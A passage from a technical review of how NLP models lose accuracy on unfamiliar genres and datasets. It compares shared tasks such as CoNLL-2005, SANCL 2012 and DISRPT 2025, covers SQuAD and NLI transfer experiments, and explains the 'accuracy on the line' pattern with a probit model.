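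To measure how much a little training on a dataset would help, Fisch and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) their BERT-Large baseline on examples from each of the six non-secret datasets in turn, then tested it on the same dataset. The average F1 rose by 4.6 points, from 57.4 to about 62. D-Net, which had not trained on any of these datasets, averaged 68.9. The fine-tuned baseline caught up with D-Net only on RelationExtraction, possibly because that dataset covers a small number of relations, such as where a person studied.

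The gain of 4.6 points is an estimate of what Calderon and colleagues call the target drop, the loss in score from not training on the target data. It is about a quarter of the 19-point gap between BERT-Large's in-domain score and its score on these six datasets. The estimate is probably too low, because the fine-tuning sets had only 674 to 2,948 questions, while the baseline had trained on up to 75,000 from each of its original datasets. Still, on five of the six datasets, a user would have done better with a stronger model than by fine-tuning the weaker one on a small amount of target data.

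### New text with the same labelling scheme

Three competitions changed the text but kept the labelling scheme the same, so their gaps are closer to an effect of genre.

The oldest, CoNLL-2005, tested semantic role labelling, which means finding who did what to whom. In "The committee approved the plan on Monday", a system has to mark the committee as the one who approves, the plan as the thing approved, and Monday as the time. Carreras and Màrquez (2005, *Introduction to the CoNLL-2005 Shared Task*) gave the teams about 40,000 labelled sentences from the Wall Street Journal. They tested the systems on 2,416 other sentences from the newspaper and on 426 from the Brown corpus, an older collection of American texts. The Brown sample is general fiction, as its file names (ck01 to ck03) show. The team that labelled the training sentences also labelled this sample.

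All 19 systems did worse on the Brown sample. They lost between 8.1 and 12.7 points of F1, with a mean loss of 10.7, and the winner's score fell from 79.4 to 67.8. But a baseline of seven hand-written rules, such as marking the first noun phrase before the verb as the one who acts, rose from 37.1 to 43.3, so the fiction was not harder in every respect. If the Brown sentences are simpler, the measured gap understates how much the systems lost because the text was unfamiliar.

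Carreras and Màrquez mainly blame the tools that analysed the grammar of each sentence before the role labelling began. Most of these tools were also trained on the Wall Street Journal. On the Brown sample, the accuracy of the tool that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on fell from 97.4 to 94.7 per cent. The F1 of Charniak's widely used parser fell from 88.3 to 80.8, and the F1 of a tool for finding clauses fell from 88.4 to 79.0. These errors carried over into each later step, where new ones were added. Carreras and Màrquez also thought that some of the teams' features might fit newspaper text too closely.

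The second competition, SANCL 2012, again used the Wall Street Journal for training, and tested parsers on unfamiliar text from Yahoo! Answers, newsgroups and reviews of local businesses (Petrov and McDonald, *Overview of the 2012 Shared Task on Parsing the Web*). Words absent from the training text made up 11.5 per cent of the newspaper test set and 23 to 30 per cent of the web test sets, by the organisers' count. Web text also has more questions, commands, sentence fragments and spelling mistakes.

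One track of the competition was for constituency parsers, which divide a sentence into nested phrases. The eight entries scored 6.8 to 10.4 F1 points lower on the average of the three web genres than on the newspaper, with a mean drop of 8.4. A baseline trained only on the newspaper dropped 11.1 points. The teams' drops may have been smaller partly because many of them used unlabelled text from the same web genres, which the organisers provided.

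The other track was for dependency parsers, which link each word to the word it depends on. The usual score is the percentage of words with both the right link and the right label, and the mean loss was 9.2 points. Part of this loss is an artefact of how Petrov and McDonald made the answer key. They converted phrase structures to dependencies automatically, and their converter made mistakes on web text that it rarely made on newspaper text, so a parser could lose points for disagreeing with a faulty answer.

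Both competitions tested systems that are now outdated. Later systems rely on pretrained networks and need far fewer separate grammatical tools, but the gap had still not closed completely for networks of moderate size in the third competition, DISRPT 2025.

DISRPT is about the structure of longer texts. In three separate tasks, systems have to divide a text into segments, find the connectives, and name the relation between two given segments. In "She stayed at home because she was ill", the connective "because" signals a relation of cause between the two segments. *The DISRPT 2025 Shared Task on Elementary Discourse Unit Segmentation, Connective Detection* (Braud, Zeldes and colleagues, 2025) used 39 datasets in 16 languages. Each team had to train a single model of at most 4 billion parameters for all the datasets in a task.

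Two of the English corpora, GUM and GENTLE, make a good comparison. GUM covers many genres and has training data, while GENTLE has only test data and was designed to cover further genres, such as poetry and medical and legal writing. *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes the winning system for naming relations, lists both corpora under the same two annotation schemes, eRST and PDTB. The table gives percentage accuracy at naming relations.

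| System | GUM, eRST | GENTLE, eRST | Gap | GUM, PDTB | GENTLE, PDTB | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeDisCo | 76.5 | 68.3 | 8.2 | 73.5 | 67.3 | 6.2 |
| HITS | 67.3 | 62.4 | 4.9 | 67.9 | 64.9 | 3.0 |
| DiscReT | 64.2 | 53.5 | 10.7 | 69.3 | 64.2 | 5.1 |
| CLaC | 62.1 | 54.0 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 63.1 | 3.1 |
| SeCoRel | 58.8 | 50.1 | 8.7 | 63.7 | 55.5 | 8.2 |

The mean gap is 8.1 points under eRST and 5.1 under PDTB. GENTLE has 2,552 relations under eRST but only 786 under PDTB, so the smallest PDTB gaps could be due to chance. As in RepEval, nobody trained a system on the unseen genres, so the gaps may exist partly because relations in some genres, such as poetry, are harder to name.

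The loss also depends on the task. All three systems that looked for connectives scored slightly or clearly higher on GENTLE than on GUM, perhaps because words like "because" are much the same in any genre. When dividing text into segments, the three systems lost at most 2 points if the organisers supplied sentence boundaries. Two teams also submitted results for text without these boundaries, and their systems lost 3.7 and 8.9 points. As in CoNLL-2005, a preparatory step that worked less well on unfamiliar text lowered the final score.

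A second pair of corpora in DISRPT suggests that labelling can matter more than genre. SciDTB and CovDTB both consist of abstracts of scientific papers, but different teams labelled them, and CovDTB is only about COVID-19. Only SciDTB has training data. The five systems scored 9 to 13 points lower on CovDTB than on SciDTB, with a mean drop of 11.0, which is more than they lost on the new genres in GENTLE. This resembles the result for SNLI, where scores also fell sharply when other people wrote and labelled the data.

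### When the ranking changed

In CoNLL-2005, the 19 systems ranked similarly on newspaper text and on fiction from the Brown corpus. Their scores on the two tests correlate at 0.96, and the top four are in the same order on both. But the winner's lead over the runner-up shrank from 1 point on the newspaper text to 0.04 points on the fiction, which is far too small to detect with 426 sentences.

Carreras and Màrquez supplied the teams with a choice of parsers. Charniak's parser, which most teams chose, was 2.8 points better than Collins's on the newspaper text but 1.2 points worse on the Brown sample.

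Similarly, at SANCL 2012, the best dependency parser on web text, DCU-Paris13, ranked only seventh on newspaper text. The best parser on newspaper text came fourth on web text, 0.9 points behind DCU-Paris13, so a user who chose a parser by its newspaper score would have lost little accuracy. Petrov and McDonald note that parsers that did better on newspaper text generally did better on web text too, but that scores on the web genres correlated much more strongly with one another than with the newspaper scores.

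In the published results for the twelve entries in the dependency track, newspaper scores correlate with average web scores at 0.90, while scores on Yahoo! Answers and on business reviews correlate at 0.99. Among the seven best newspaper parsers, the first correlation falls to 0.33 and the second to 0.91. Limiting the comparison to these seven narrows the range of newspaper scores, which by itself lowers the first correlation. Even so, scores on one kind of web text predicted scores on another kind better than the in-domain newspaper scores did.

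In DISRPT, DeDisCo was the best system at labeling relations on both GUM and GENTLE under both schemes. At segmenting text without sentence boundaries, SeCoRel scored 0.4 points higher than the other entry on GUM but almost 5 points lower on GENTLE. SeCoRel used hand-written rules to find the sentences, while the other entry used a pretrained model.

The ranking changed most in SemEval-2013 Task 7, in which systems marked students' answers to science questions. Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues (2013) designed it partly to test entailment, since a correct answer, read together with the question, should entail the teacher's reference answer. In the hardest version, systems chose among five labels, including correct, contradictory and irrelevant.

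SciEntsBank, the larger of the two collections of answers, has three test sets. The first contains new answers to questions from the training data, the second has answers to new questions on the same topics, and the third has answers on three topics absent from the training data. The genre, short answers by students, stays the same. The table gives F1 averaged over the labels, with more weight on common labels.

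| System | New answers | New questions | New topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS-2 | 62.5 | 35.6 | 43.4 |
| CoMeT | 59.8 | 29.9 | 25.2 |
| UKP-BIU | 59.0 | 39.7 | 40.7 |
| SoftCardinality | 53.7 | 49.2 | 47.1 |
| ETS-1 | 53.5 | 48.7 | 44.7 |
| EHUALM | 52.5 | 44.6 | 43.7 |
| LIMSIILES | 41.9 | 45.6 | 42.2 |
| CELI | 37.2 | 38.9 | 36.7 |
| CNGL | 26.6 | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Word-overlap baseline | 43.5 | 40.2 | 39.6 |

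CoMeT came second on new answers and last on new topics, where it scored 25.2, barely higher than the 24.9 from marking every answer correct. Three systems each kept roughly the same score throughout. The correlation between scores on new answers and new topics was only 0.32.

Most of the loss came from the new questions. The mean score of the nine entries fell from 49.6 on new answers to 40.2 on new questions, and then only to 39.2 on new topics. A system can learn which wordings the markers accepted for the questions in its training data, but this helps little with other questions, even on the same topic. Systems that relied on it would do very well on new answers and lose their advantage on new questions and topics.

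The systems' designs only partly support this explanation. The SoftCardinality and CELI teams emphasised general measures of text similarity, which do not depend on the question, and their systems scored 6.6 and 0.5 points lower, respectively, on new topics than on new answers. But the ETS team also emphasised such measures, and one of its two entries scored 19 points lower.

### The competitions compared

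The table compares these results with those from RepEval. Each gap is measured in points of that competition's own score, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Competition | What changed | Systems | Mean gap | Correlation | Did the ranking hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepEval 2017, inference | Genre of the premises | 7 | 0.0 | 0.98 | Yes, except for one pair |
| MRQA 2019, reading comprehension | Passages, questions and labelling | 11 | 13.5 | 0.99 | Yes, except for three close pairs |
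| CoNLL-2005, semantic roles | Newspaper to fiction | 19 | 10.7 | 0.96 | Mostly; same top four |
| SANCL 2012, constituency parsing | Newspaper to web | 8 | 8.4 | 0.89 | Mostly; same winner |
| SANCL 2012, dependency parsing | Newspaper to web, plus conversion errors | 12 | 9.2 | 0.90 | Partly; the winner was seventh in-domain |
| SemEval-2013 Task 7, five labels | Questions and topics | 9 | 10.4 | 0.32 | No |
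| DISRPT 2025, relations (eRST) | Many genres to others | 5 | 8.1 | 0.96 | Yes, except for one pair |

RepEval is the only competition in the table with no gap. This may be because its systems learned from five genres, while those in CoNLL-2005 and SANCL 2012 learned from a single newspaper. But the systems in DISRPT lost accuracy on GENTLE even though GUM, their training data, covers many genres. The genres in GENTLE may be more unusual than RepEval's unseen genres, such as letters and face-to-face conversation. The RepEval result is a poor basis for expecting equal scores on new text in other tasks.

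The correlations are uncertain because there are so few systems. With five systems, a correlation of 0.96 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.5 to nearly 1. That interval assumes the systems are independent, but many are closely related. In MRQA, every system with a published base model used BERT or XLNet. In CoNLL-2005, 14 of the 19 systems worked mainly from the output of Charniak's parser, so they all lost accuracy when it made more mistakes on fiction. Systems that share weaknesses tend to lose similar amounts of accuracy and keep their order, so the correlations are weak evidence of how a system with a different design would rank.

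Teams also choose what to submit. A developer who sees that a system does well on familiar text but badly on development data from elsewhere will probably drop it, and such systems would weaken the correlation. The incentive to drop them was especially strong in MRQA, which ranked systems only by their out-of-domain score. But this selection can't explain every high correlation. In CoNLL-2005 the correlation is 0.96, even though teams had no development data from the Brown corpus and so could not drop a system for doing badly on it.

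Apart from the small BERT-Large experiment in MRQA, none of the organisers report training a system on the unfamiliar text. Part of each gap may therefore reflect harder test items, as may also be true of the gaps between MultiNLI genres.

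## Experiments that change only the source of the text

In most of these competitions, the questions, the labelling or the difficulty of the items changed along with the text, so the gaps do not measure how much the new genre alone lowered accuracy. Experimenters can estimate that effect more closely by using the same procedure to write questions about several kinds of text.

### One procedure, four sources of text

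In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets for SQuAD, a dataset of questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. The new passages came from other Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The researchers matched the passages' lengths to SQuAD's and gave crowdworkers the original interface, instructions and time per task, at the original pay adjusted for inflation. Each new test set has between 7,900 and 10,100 questions.

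They then ran more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard, as submitted, on the new questions. Some of the researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set, after practising on 500 from the training data. The table compares scores on the new sets with scores on the original SQuAD test, in points of word-overlap F1. The slope is the average gain on the new set for each point gained on the original test, and R² is the share of the variation in new scores that a straight line accounts for.

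| New test set | Mean drop, models | Drop, humans | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The Wikipedia row is a control because the source of the text stays the same. Models still lost 1.5 points on it because different workers wrote new questions about new articles. The change of source therefore accounts for about 2 points of the loss on the New York Times, 12 or 13 on Reddit and 16 on Amazon. The Reddit loss is about as large as the mean gap in MRQA 2019, where the questions and the labelling changed too.

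Measured against the same control, people did 2.6 points better on the newspaper and only 0.2 to 0.3 points worse on Reddit and Amazon.

The slopes above 1 mean that better models generally lost fewer points on new text. AllenNLP BiDAF, one of the weaker models, fell from 77.2 on SQuAD to 56.2 on Amazon, while XLNet-123 fell from 94.9 to 85.7. Gains on Wikipedia questions thus came with larger gains on product reviews. Some top models were exceptions. XLNet, the best model on SQuAD, came fifth on Amazon and lost nearly 10 points on the New York Times, where BERT lost about 2.

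### The three parts of a score difference

A model can score differently on an old and a new test set for three reasons, which Miller and colleagues separate in an equation. They write it for errors; for scores it is

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)].

Here S is the original test set and D is the distribution it was sampled from. S′ and D′ are the new test set and its distribution. The middle terms cancel, so the equation always holds.

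The first bracket is the adaptivity gap. When developers try many versions of a model on the same test set and keep the best, they partly select versions that happen to suit those questions. The selected versions then score higher on S than they would on fresh questions from D.

The second bracket is the distribution gap, the change in score from one source of questions to the other. It is the only part that concerns genre. The third is sampling error, which arises because the new questions may by chance be easier or harder than is typical of their source. This error is about 0.6 points in either direction on the new Wikipedia set.

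Researchers can observe only the total change in score, but they can estimate the adaptivity gap from the Wikipedia set, because it has the same source as the old test and its distribution gap should be close to zero. When Miller and colleagues plotted new scores against old ones, they found a straight line. If developers had fitted their models to the old test, the latest and highest-scoring models would have lost the most, and the line would have flattened at the top.

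The line's slope of 0.92 means that stronger models lost slightly more. XLNet lost 2.7 points, while AllenNLP BiDAF lost only 0.7. But people, who had not adapted to the old test, also lost 2.7 points. The same pattern would appear if the new set had a few more faulty questions or answers than the old one, and models scored 0.9 points higher on average after the researchers filtered these out by hand.

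The distribution gap, which Calderon and colleagues would call a source drop, combines the loss from unfamiliar text with any difference in difficulty. Miller and colleagues tested several explanations based on difficulty. For instance, they calculated each model's SQuAD score for each type of answer, such as numbers or names, and reweighted these scores by how common each type was on Reddit. This predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points, but the actual loss was 14. A similar calculation for differences in sentence structure between question and answer predicted a loss of 1.9 points.

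They also labelled by hand the kind of reasoning needed for 192 questions from each set. About 20 per cent of the Reddit questions required world knowledge to match the question's wording to the passage, compared with 8 per cent in SQuAD. But reweighting by these categories explained almost none of the drop in scores.

The human scores are better evidence against difficulty as the main cause, because they show that people could answer the questions. But Reddit posts could be as easy as Wikipedia for people and still be harder for models, even models trained on Reddit. Miller and colleagues built only test sets, so they could not check this.

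### Single genres of MultiNLI

Williams and colleagues trained their word-sum model on one genre at a time. For each of the five genres with training data, the model trained on that genre was the most accurate on it. Even this very simple model therefore lost some accuracy when it was tested on a genre it hadn't been trained on.

How much accuracy fell depended on which genre replaced the matching one in training. The model trained on telephone conversations did best on face-to-face conversation. Both genres are speech, and their annotators got the same instructions, so either similarity could explain the result. Slate and Verbatim also shared instructions, which leaves the same uncertainty about why the Slate model did well on Verbatim. Shared instructions can't explain why the Slate model was also the best on the 9/11 report, which had its own instructions.

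Williams and colleagues trained one more model on about 82,500 pairs from SNLI, the corpus of photograph captions, roughly as many as each MultiNLI genre provides. On each MultiNLI genre, this model was less accurate than every model trained on a different MultiNLI genre. For example, the model trained on travel guides was more accurate on telephone speech than the model trained on captions.

Captions lack much of the language that the other genres contain. Modal verbs such as "might" occur in fewer than 1 per cent of SNLI pairs but in 28 per cent of MultiNLI pairs, and negation occurs in 5 per cent of SNLI pairs and 31 per cent of MultiNLI pairs. A model trained on captions has therefore seen few examples to learn these words from. But different workers wrote the hypotheses for the two datasets, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the captions from the effect of the workers.

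### Transfer between SNLI and MultiNLI

Williams and colleagues' models did far worse on SNLI when trained on MultiNLI than when trained on SNLI. In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) trained six models on each corpus and tested them on the other. The two corpora have similar instructions and the same three labels, so they differ mainly in the text and in who wrote the hypotheses. The table gives accuracy in percent, and each drop is measured on a single test set.

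| Model | SNLI test, trained on SNLI | SNLI test, trained on MultiNLI | Loss | MultiNLI test, trained on MultiNLI | MultiNLI test, trained on SNLI | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 86.1 | 63.8 | 22.3 | 73.1 | 55.7 | 17.4 |
| HBMP | 86.6 | 65.3 | 21.3 | 73.2 | 56.3 | 16.9 |
| ESIM | 88.0 | 66.4 | 21.6 | 76.8 | 59.2 | 17.6 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 68.5 | 20.1 | 77.3 | 61.7 | 15.6 |
| ESIM + ELMo | 88.6 | 69.1 | 19.5 | 80.2 | 64.2 | 16.0 |
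| BERT-base | 90.4 | 80.4 | 10.0 | 84.0 | 75.5 | 8.5 |

BERT, a pretrained network, lost about half as much accuracy as the other models. The size of the loss also depends on the implementation. ESIM trained on MultiNLI scored 5.7 points higher on SNLI in this study than in Williams and colleagues' version, although the two versions differed by only 1.3 points when trained on SNLI.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculated the drops differently, comparing each model's score on the other corpus with its score on the corpus it was trained on. By that measure, models trained on SNLI lost 15 to 30 points and models trained on MultiNLI only 4 to 11. They concluded that training on several genres helps, but their comparison favors the models trained on MultiNLI because SNLI's captions are an easier test. When the test set stays fixed, as in the table, the models trained on MultiNLI lost slightly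 more than those trained on SNLI. SNLI's larger training set may explain some of that difference, but these results are not evidence that training on several genres helped.

A later experiment gives better evidence because its two training sets were the same size. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 pairs from either SNLI or MultiNLI. On SNLI, the model scored 92.5 per cent after training on SNLI and 91.4 after training on MultiNLI, a loss of 1.1 points. On the matched MultiNLI genres, it scored 90.7 after training on MultiNLI and 86.9 after training on SNLI, a loss of 3.8 points. In this experiment, training on MultiNLI, the more varied corpus, did transfer better to the other corpus.

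The review *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) still cites Talman and Chatzikyriakidis for the view that BERT has difficulty with cases that differ substantially from its training data. Most of that difficulty has since disappeared for transfer between these two corpora.

In RepEval, equal scores on seen and unseen genres could have hidden a loss if the unseen genres were easier. The models trained on SNLI also help check for this. They were trained on captions, so all ten MultiNLI genres are new to them, and their matched and mismatched scores should differ only if one group of genres is harder. Stacey and colleagues report both scores for six such models. On average, the models scored 0.1 points higher on the mismatched genres, with a margin of error of about 1 point.

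The two groups therefore seem about equally hard, at least for recent pretrained models. Different genres may have been hard for the small networks of 2017, but the similar difficulty makes it more likely that testing those networks on unseen genres really lowered their accuracy only a little.

### How the items were made

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested their models on SICK, which differs from SNLI more in how the sentence pairs were made than in genre. Its sentences come from descriptions of photographs and videos, much like SNLI's, but a program produced the pairs. BERT trained on SNLI scored 75.5 per cent on MultiNLI, which has new genres but used similar instructions, and only 56.9 per cent on SICK. The other five models scored between 53 and 57 per cent on SICK. Training on SNLI and MultiNLI together raised BERT's SICK score to only 59.1 per cent.

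One reason is that SICK's labels follow a narrower definition of contradiction. In one pair, the first sentence describes a child running over fallen leaves, and the second describes a child lying on a leaf-covered road. The official label is neutral, presumably because there could be two children. BERT answered contradiction, in line with the SNLI convention that both sentences describe the same scene. This is an example of label shift. SICK was too small to use as training data in this experiment, so its difficulty for a model trained on it is unknown.

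Fine-tuning can teach a model such conventions as well as features of the text. In experiments by Stacey and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini scored 85.0 per cent on SNLI before fine-tuning. Training on SNLI added 7.4 points, and training on MultiNLI, which contains no captions, added 6.4. A dataset of other genres, created by a similar procedure, therefore produced most of the gain that came from SNLI's own training data.

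In a medical experiment, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) separated style, subject and dataset more finely. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input, to predict whether a proposed answer to an exam question was correct. They measured how well the probe transferred, which may differ from the accuracy of the model's own answers.

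In the test of style, an AI model rewrote 500 exam questions and their answers as textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and casual internet language. The probe was trained on the textbook style, where its AUROC averaged 0.775 across four language models. AUROC is the probability that the probe rates a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Change from the training data | Mean loss in AUROC |
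|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Another exam collection, MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Another exam collection, MedMCQA | 0.21 |

All three exam collections consist of multiple-choice medical questions, yet moving to MedMCQA lowered accuracy twice as much as changing the writing style did. Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in the format of the training questions, with the answers unchanged, did not change accuracy. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the drop comes from how the examiners wrote the wrong answers, but they reached this explanation by elimination and did not test it.

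Labelling differences also complicate cross-dataset tests on other tasks. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) covers seven English datasets for coreference, the task of finding expressions that refer to the same thing. The datasets define and mark coreference differently, so a model's score on a new one reflects those differences as well as its ability to generalise. In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (2025), models for finding arguments in text rarely transferred well to a new genre or a new definition of an argument.

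### Distance from the training text

When the procedure is held fixed, models seem to lose more accuracy on text that differs more from their training text. SQuAD models lost little on newspaper articles, which are edited factual prose like their Wikipedia training text, and far more on posts and reviews by ordinary users.

Accuracy can fall as passages become less similar to a model's training data, even when all the passages come from Wikipedia. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) kept reading questions fixed and replaced the passages with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history that still contained the answer. They then sorted the versions by similarity to the text in each model's training data. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 fell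 from 71.1 per cent on the most similar passages to 12.5 per cent on the least similar. People's accuracy did not fall consistently as similarity decreased.

A score of 12.5 per cent is far worse than guessing. It could be this low because Wu and colleagues kept only the questions that the model got wrong without the passage. When given heavily edited passages, the model seems mostly to have repeated those wrong answers. The size of the fall is therefore a poor guide to how far scores would fall on ordinary reading tests. The eight models were also small, with at most 13 billion parameters.

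The same change of style can lower accuracy more in one genre than in another. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) added emoji and other noise to existing NLI items. With both kinds of change, GPT-4o-mini lost 6.3 points on SNLI but only 1.0 on MultiNLI. RoBERTa, a smaller pretrained network, lost 11.0 and 2.6 points after fine-tuning. SNLI's captions cover a narrow range of scenes, and replacing a single important word with an emoji can remove the information that the label depends on.

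Nobody has a measure of distance that reliably predicts these losses. Mishra and colleagues also tried their probe on 84 medical questions that members of the public had posted online. By every surface measure they used, these questions were further from the training questions than MedMCQA was. Yet the probe scored 0.68 and 0.70 on them for the two larger language models, while it never scored above 0.60 on MedMCQA.

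### Variety and quantity of training data

With a more varied training set, fewer genres should differ greatly from the training data. In MultiNLI, the word-sum model trained on all five genres scored 63.2 per cent on the 9/11 report, and the best model trained on a single genre scored 55.6. On Verbatim, the scores were 62.7 and 57.2. But the model trained on five genres also had about five times as much data, so variety may explain only part of the difference.

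Two experiments that controlled for the amount of training data had less encouraging results. Mishra and colleagues trained a probe on a mixture of all four writing styles, with no more examples than before. On the three styles that were new to the textbook probe, the mixed probe recovered 0.06 of the 0.10 that the textbook probe had lost. But averaged over all four styles, it did no better than a probe trained only on patients' questions (0.729 against 0.728).

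*When Writing Style Drifts* (2026) covers authorship verification, the task of deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. Training on mixed genres improved the results at first, but the benefit disappeared once the researchers gave every genre the same text length and amount of training data. The F1 for each pair of different genres then fell to 0.67 or 0.68. If half the test pairs share an author, a model that always answers "same author" gets an F1 of 0.67, so these models may have learned nothing that transferred. Authorship verification is an unusually hard case because genre directly changes a writer's style.

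Stacey and colleagues' results, all from training on 10,000 pairs, give more support to using varied training text. GPT-4o-mini scored 85.6 per cent on SciTail, an NLI dataset made from science questions, after training on MultiNLI, and 72.6 per cent after training on SNLI. Training on MultiNLI also raised its score on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, by 2 points compared with SNLI. But on six datasets that were harder for the model, it averaged 59.6 after training on SNLI and 56.8 after training on MultiNLI.

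They also replaced 15 per cent of the training pairs with longer, more complex examples that GPT-4o-mini had written for a range of domains. Average accuracy on the five easier test sets rose from 79.6 to 82.2 per cent when the original pairs came from SNLI. With pairs from MultiNLI, which already covers five genres, the average on a similar group of test sets rose only from 85.6 to 85.9 per cent.

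Training on more datasets does not always help either. Miller and colleagues tested several MRQA 2019 systems trained on SQuAD and five other datasets. Delphi, the best of them, scored higher on Reddit and Amazon than any model trained on SQuAD alone, and well above what its SQuAD score would predict. Many of the other systems scored little or no higher than the trend for models trained only on SQuAD would predict.

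## Correlations across many models

Delphi's scores on Reddit and Amazon stand out when compared with the trend across many models trained only on SQuAD. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such trends in more than 3,000 image models. They found that out-of-domain accuracy often rises linearly with in-domain accuracy, a pattern researchers now call accuracy on the line. If the pattern holds for text, a user who knows how a few models score on a new genre can predict another model's score there from its benchmark result alone.

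### The line in image recognition

Miller, Taori and colleagues trained many models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, on the same images. They tested each model on held-out images from the same source and on images from other sources. The table gives R² for a straight line fitted to the two accuracies, after rescaling both.

| Training images | New images | Models | R² |
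|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small pictures of objects | CIFAR-10.2, a later set made in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, pictures from another collection | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras (pretrained models) | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras (models trained from scratch) | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

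On CIFAR-10, varying a model's size, stopping its training early or giving it as little as 1 per cent of the training data changed its in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy along the same linear trend.

Older theory did not predict this. It bounds the difference between the two accuracies by a distance d between the old distribution D and the new one D′:

|A(D) − A(D′)| ≤ d(D, D′).

Such a bound makes accuracy on new data predictable only when it is close to the original accuracy. In the image experiments, the two were often far apart, but accuracy on the new data was still predictable.

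The relationship between in-domain accuracy and accuracy on new data is not always linear. In one dataset, models detect tumours in tissue images, and the new images come from a hospital that contributed no training data. Models with an in-domain accuracy of 95 per cent scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, the accuracy expected from guessing, to 95 per cent at the new hospital.

### The probit scale

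Accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, and equal gains in accuracy are not equal improvements. Going from 90 to 95 per cent removes half of a model's errors, while going from 50 to 55 removes only a tenth. Miller, Taori and colleagues therefore rescaled both accuracies with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which made the trends much straighter.

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and the probit is the inverse of this function. An accuracy of 50 per cent has a probit of 0, 84 per cent has a probit of about 1, and 97.7 per cent has a probit of about 2. Raising accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent increases the probit by 0.36, while raising it from 50 to 55 per cent increases it by 0.13. Some researchers instead use the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which has a similar shape.

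A simple model of the data shows why the probit can produce a straight line. Suppose there are two equally common labels, y = 1 and y = −1, and the input x is a list of d numbers,

x = yμ + σε,

where μ is the signal, σ is the size of the noise and ε is standard normal noise. The inputs of each class then form a Gaussian cloud, one centred on μ and the other on −μ. A linear model with weights w answers with the sign of w·x, so it is right when y(w·x) is positive. This quantity equals w·μ plus normal noise with standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The model's accuracy is therefore

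A = Φ( w·μ / (σ‖w‖) ), or Φ⁻¹(A) = w·μ / (σ‖w‖).

The probit of the accuracy is the ratio of signal to noise in the model's output. Now suppose that a new genre multiplies the signal by a and the noise by g. The words that reveal the label might be rarer, for instance, or the spelling more erratic. The new accuracy A′ satisfies

Φ⁻¹(A′) = a(w·μ) / (gσ‖w‖) = (a/g) Φ⁻¹(A).

The slope a/g does not depend on the weights, so every linear model lies on the same line. If a/g is 0.8, a model with 90 per cent in-domain accuracy has a probit of 1.28 in-domain and 0.8 × 1.28 ≈ 1.02 on the new genre, which is an accuracy of about 85 per cent.

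| In-domain accuracy | Accuracy on the new genre | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60.0 | 58.0 | 2.0 |
| 70.0 | 66.3 | 3.7 |
| 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| 90.0 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| 95.0 | 90.6 | 4.4 |
| 99.0 | 96.9 | 2.1 |

As in-domain accuracy rises, the gap between it and accuracy on the new genre first grows and then shrinks, although the shift is the same for every model. Between 90 and 95 per cent in-domain accuracy, each extra point comes with almost 1.2 points on the new genre. This could partly explain why Miller, Krauth and colleagues, using unscaled F1, found slopes above 1 for SQuAD models on Reddit and Amazon. A strong model may lose fewer points than a weak one only because it is further along the same line.

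Miller, Taori and colleagues also let the signal move by an amount b in a random direction. They proved that the line still holds approximately: with probability at least 1 − δ,

|Φ⁻¹(A′) − (a/g) Φ⁻¹(A)| ≤ (b/(gσ)) √(2 ln(2/δ)/d).

With b = 0.5, g = σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the deviation is at most 0.14 on the probit scale if the input has 100 numbers, and at most 0.004 if it has 100,000. The limit is lower for larger inputs because a random direction in many dimensions is almost certain to be nearly unrelated to any particular model's weights. The proof covers only linear models, but in simulations nearest-neighbour and other non-linear models followed the same trend.

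A strong correlation also depends on how the noise varies. When Miller, Taori and colleagues added noise that was equally strong in every direction to the CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise varied in the same way as the images.

### A feature that reverses

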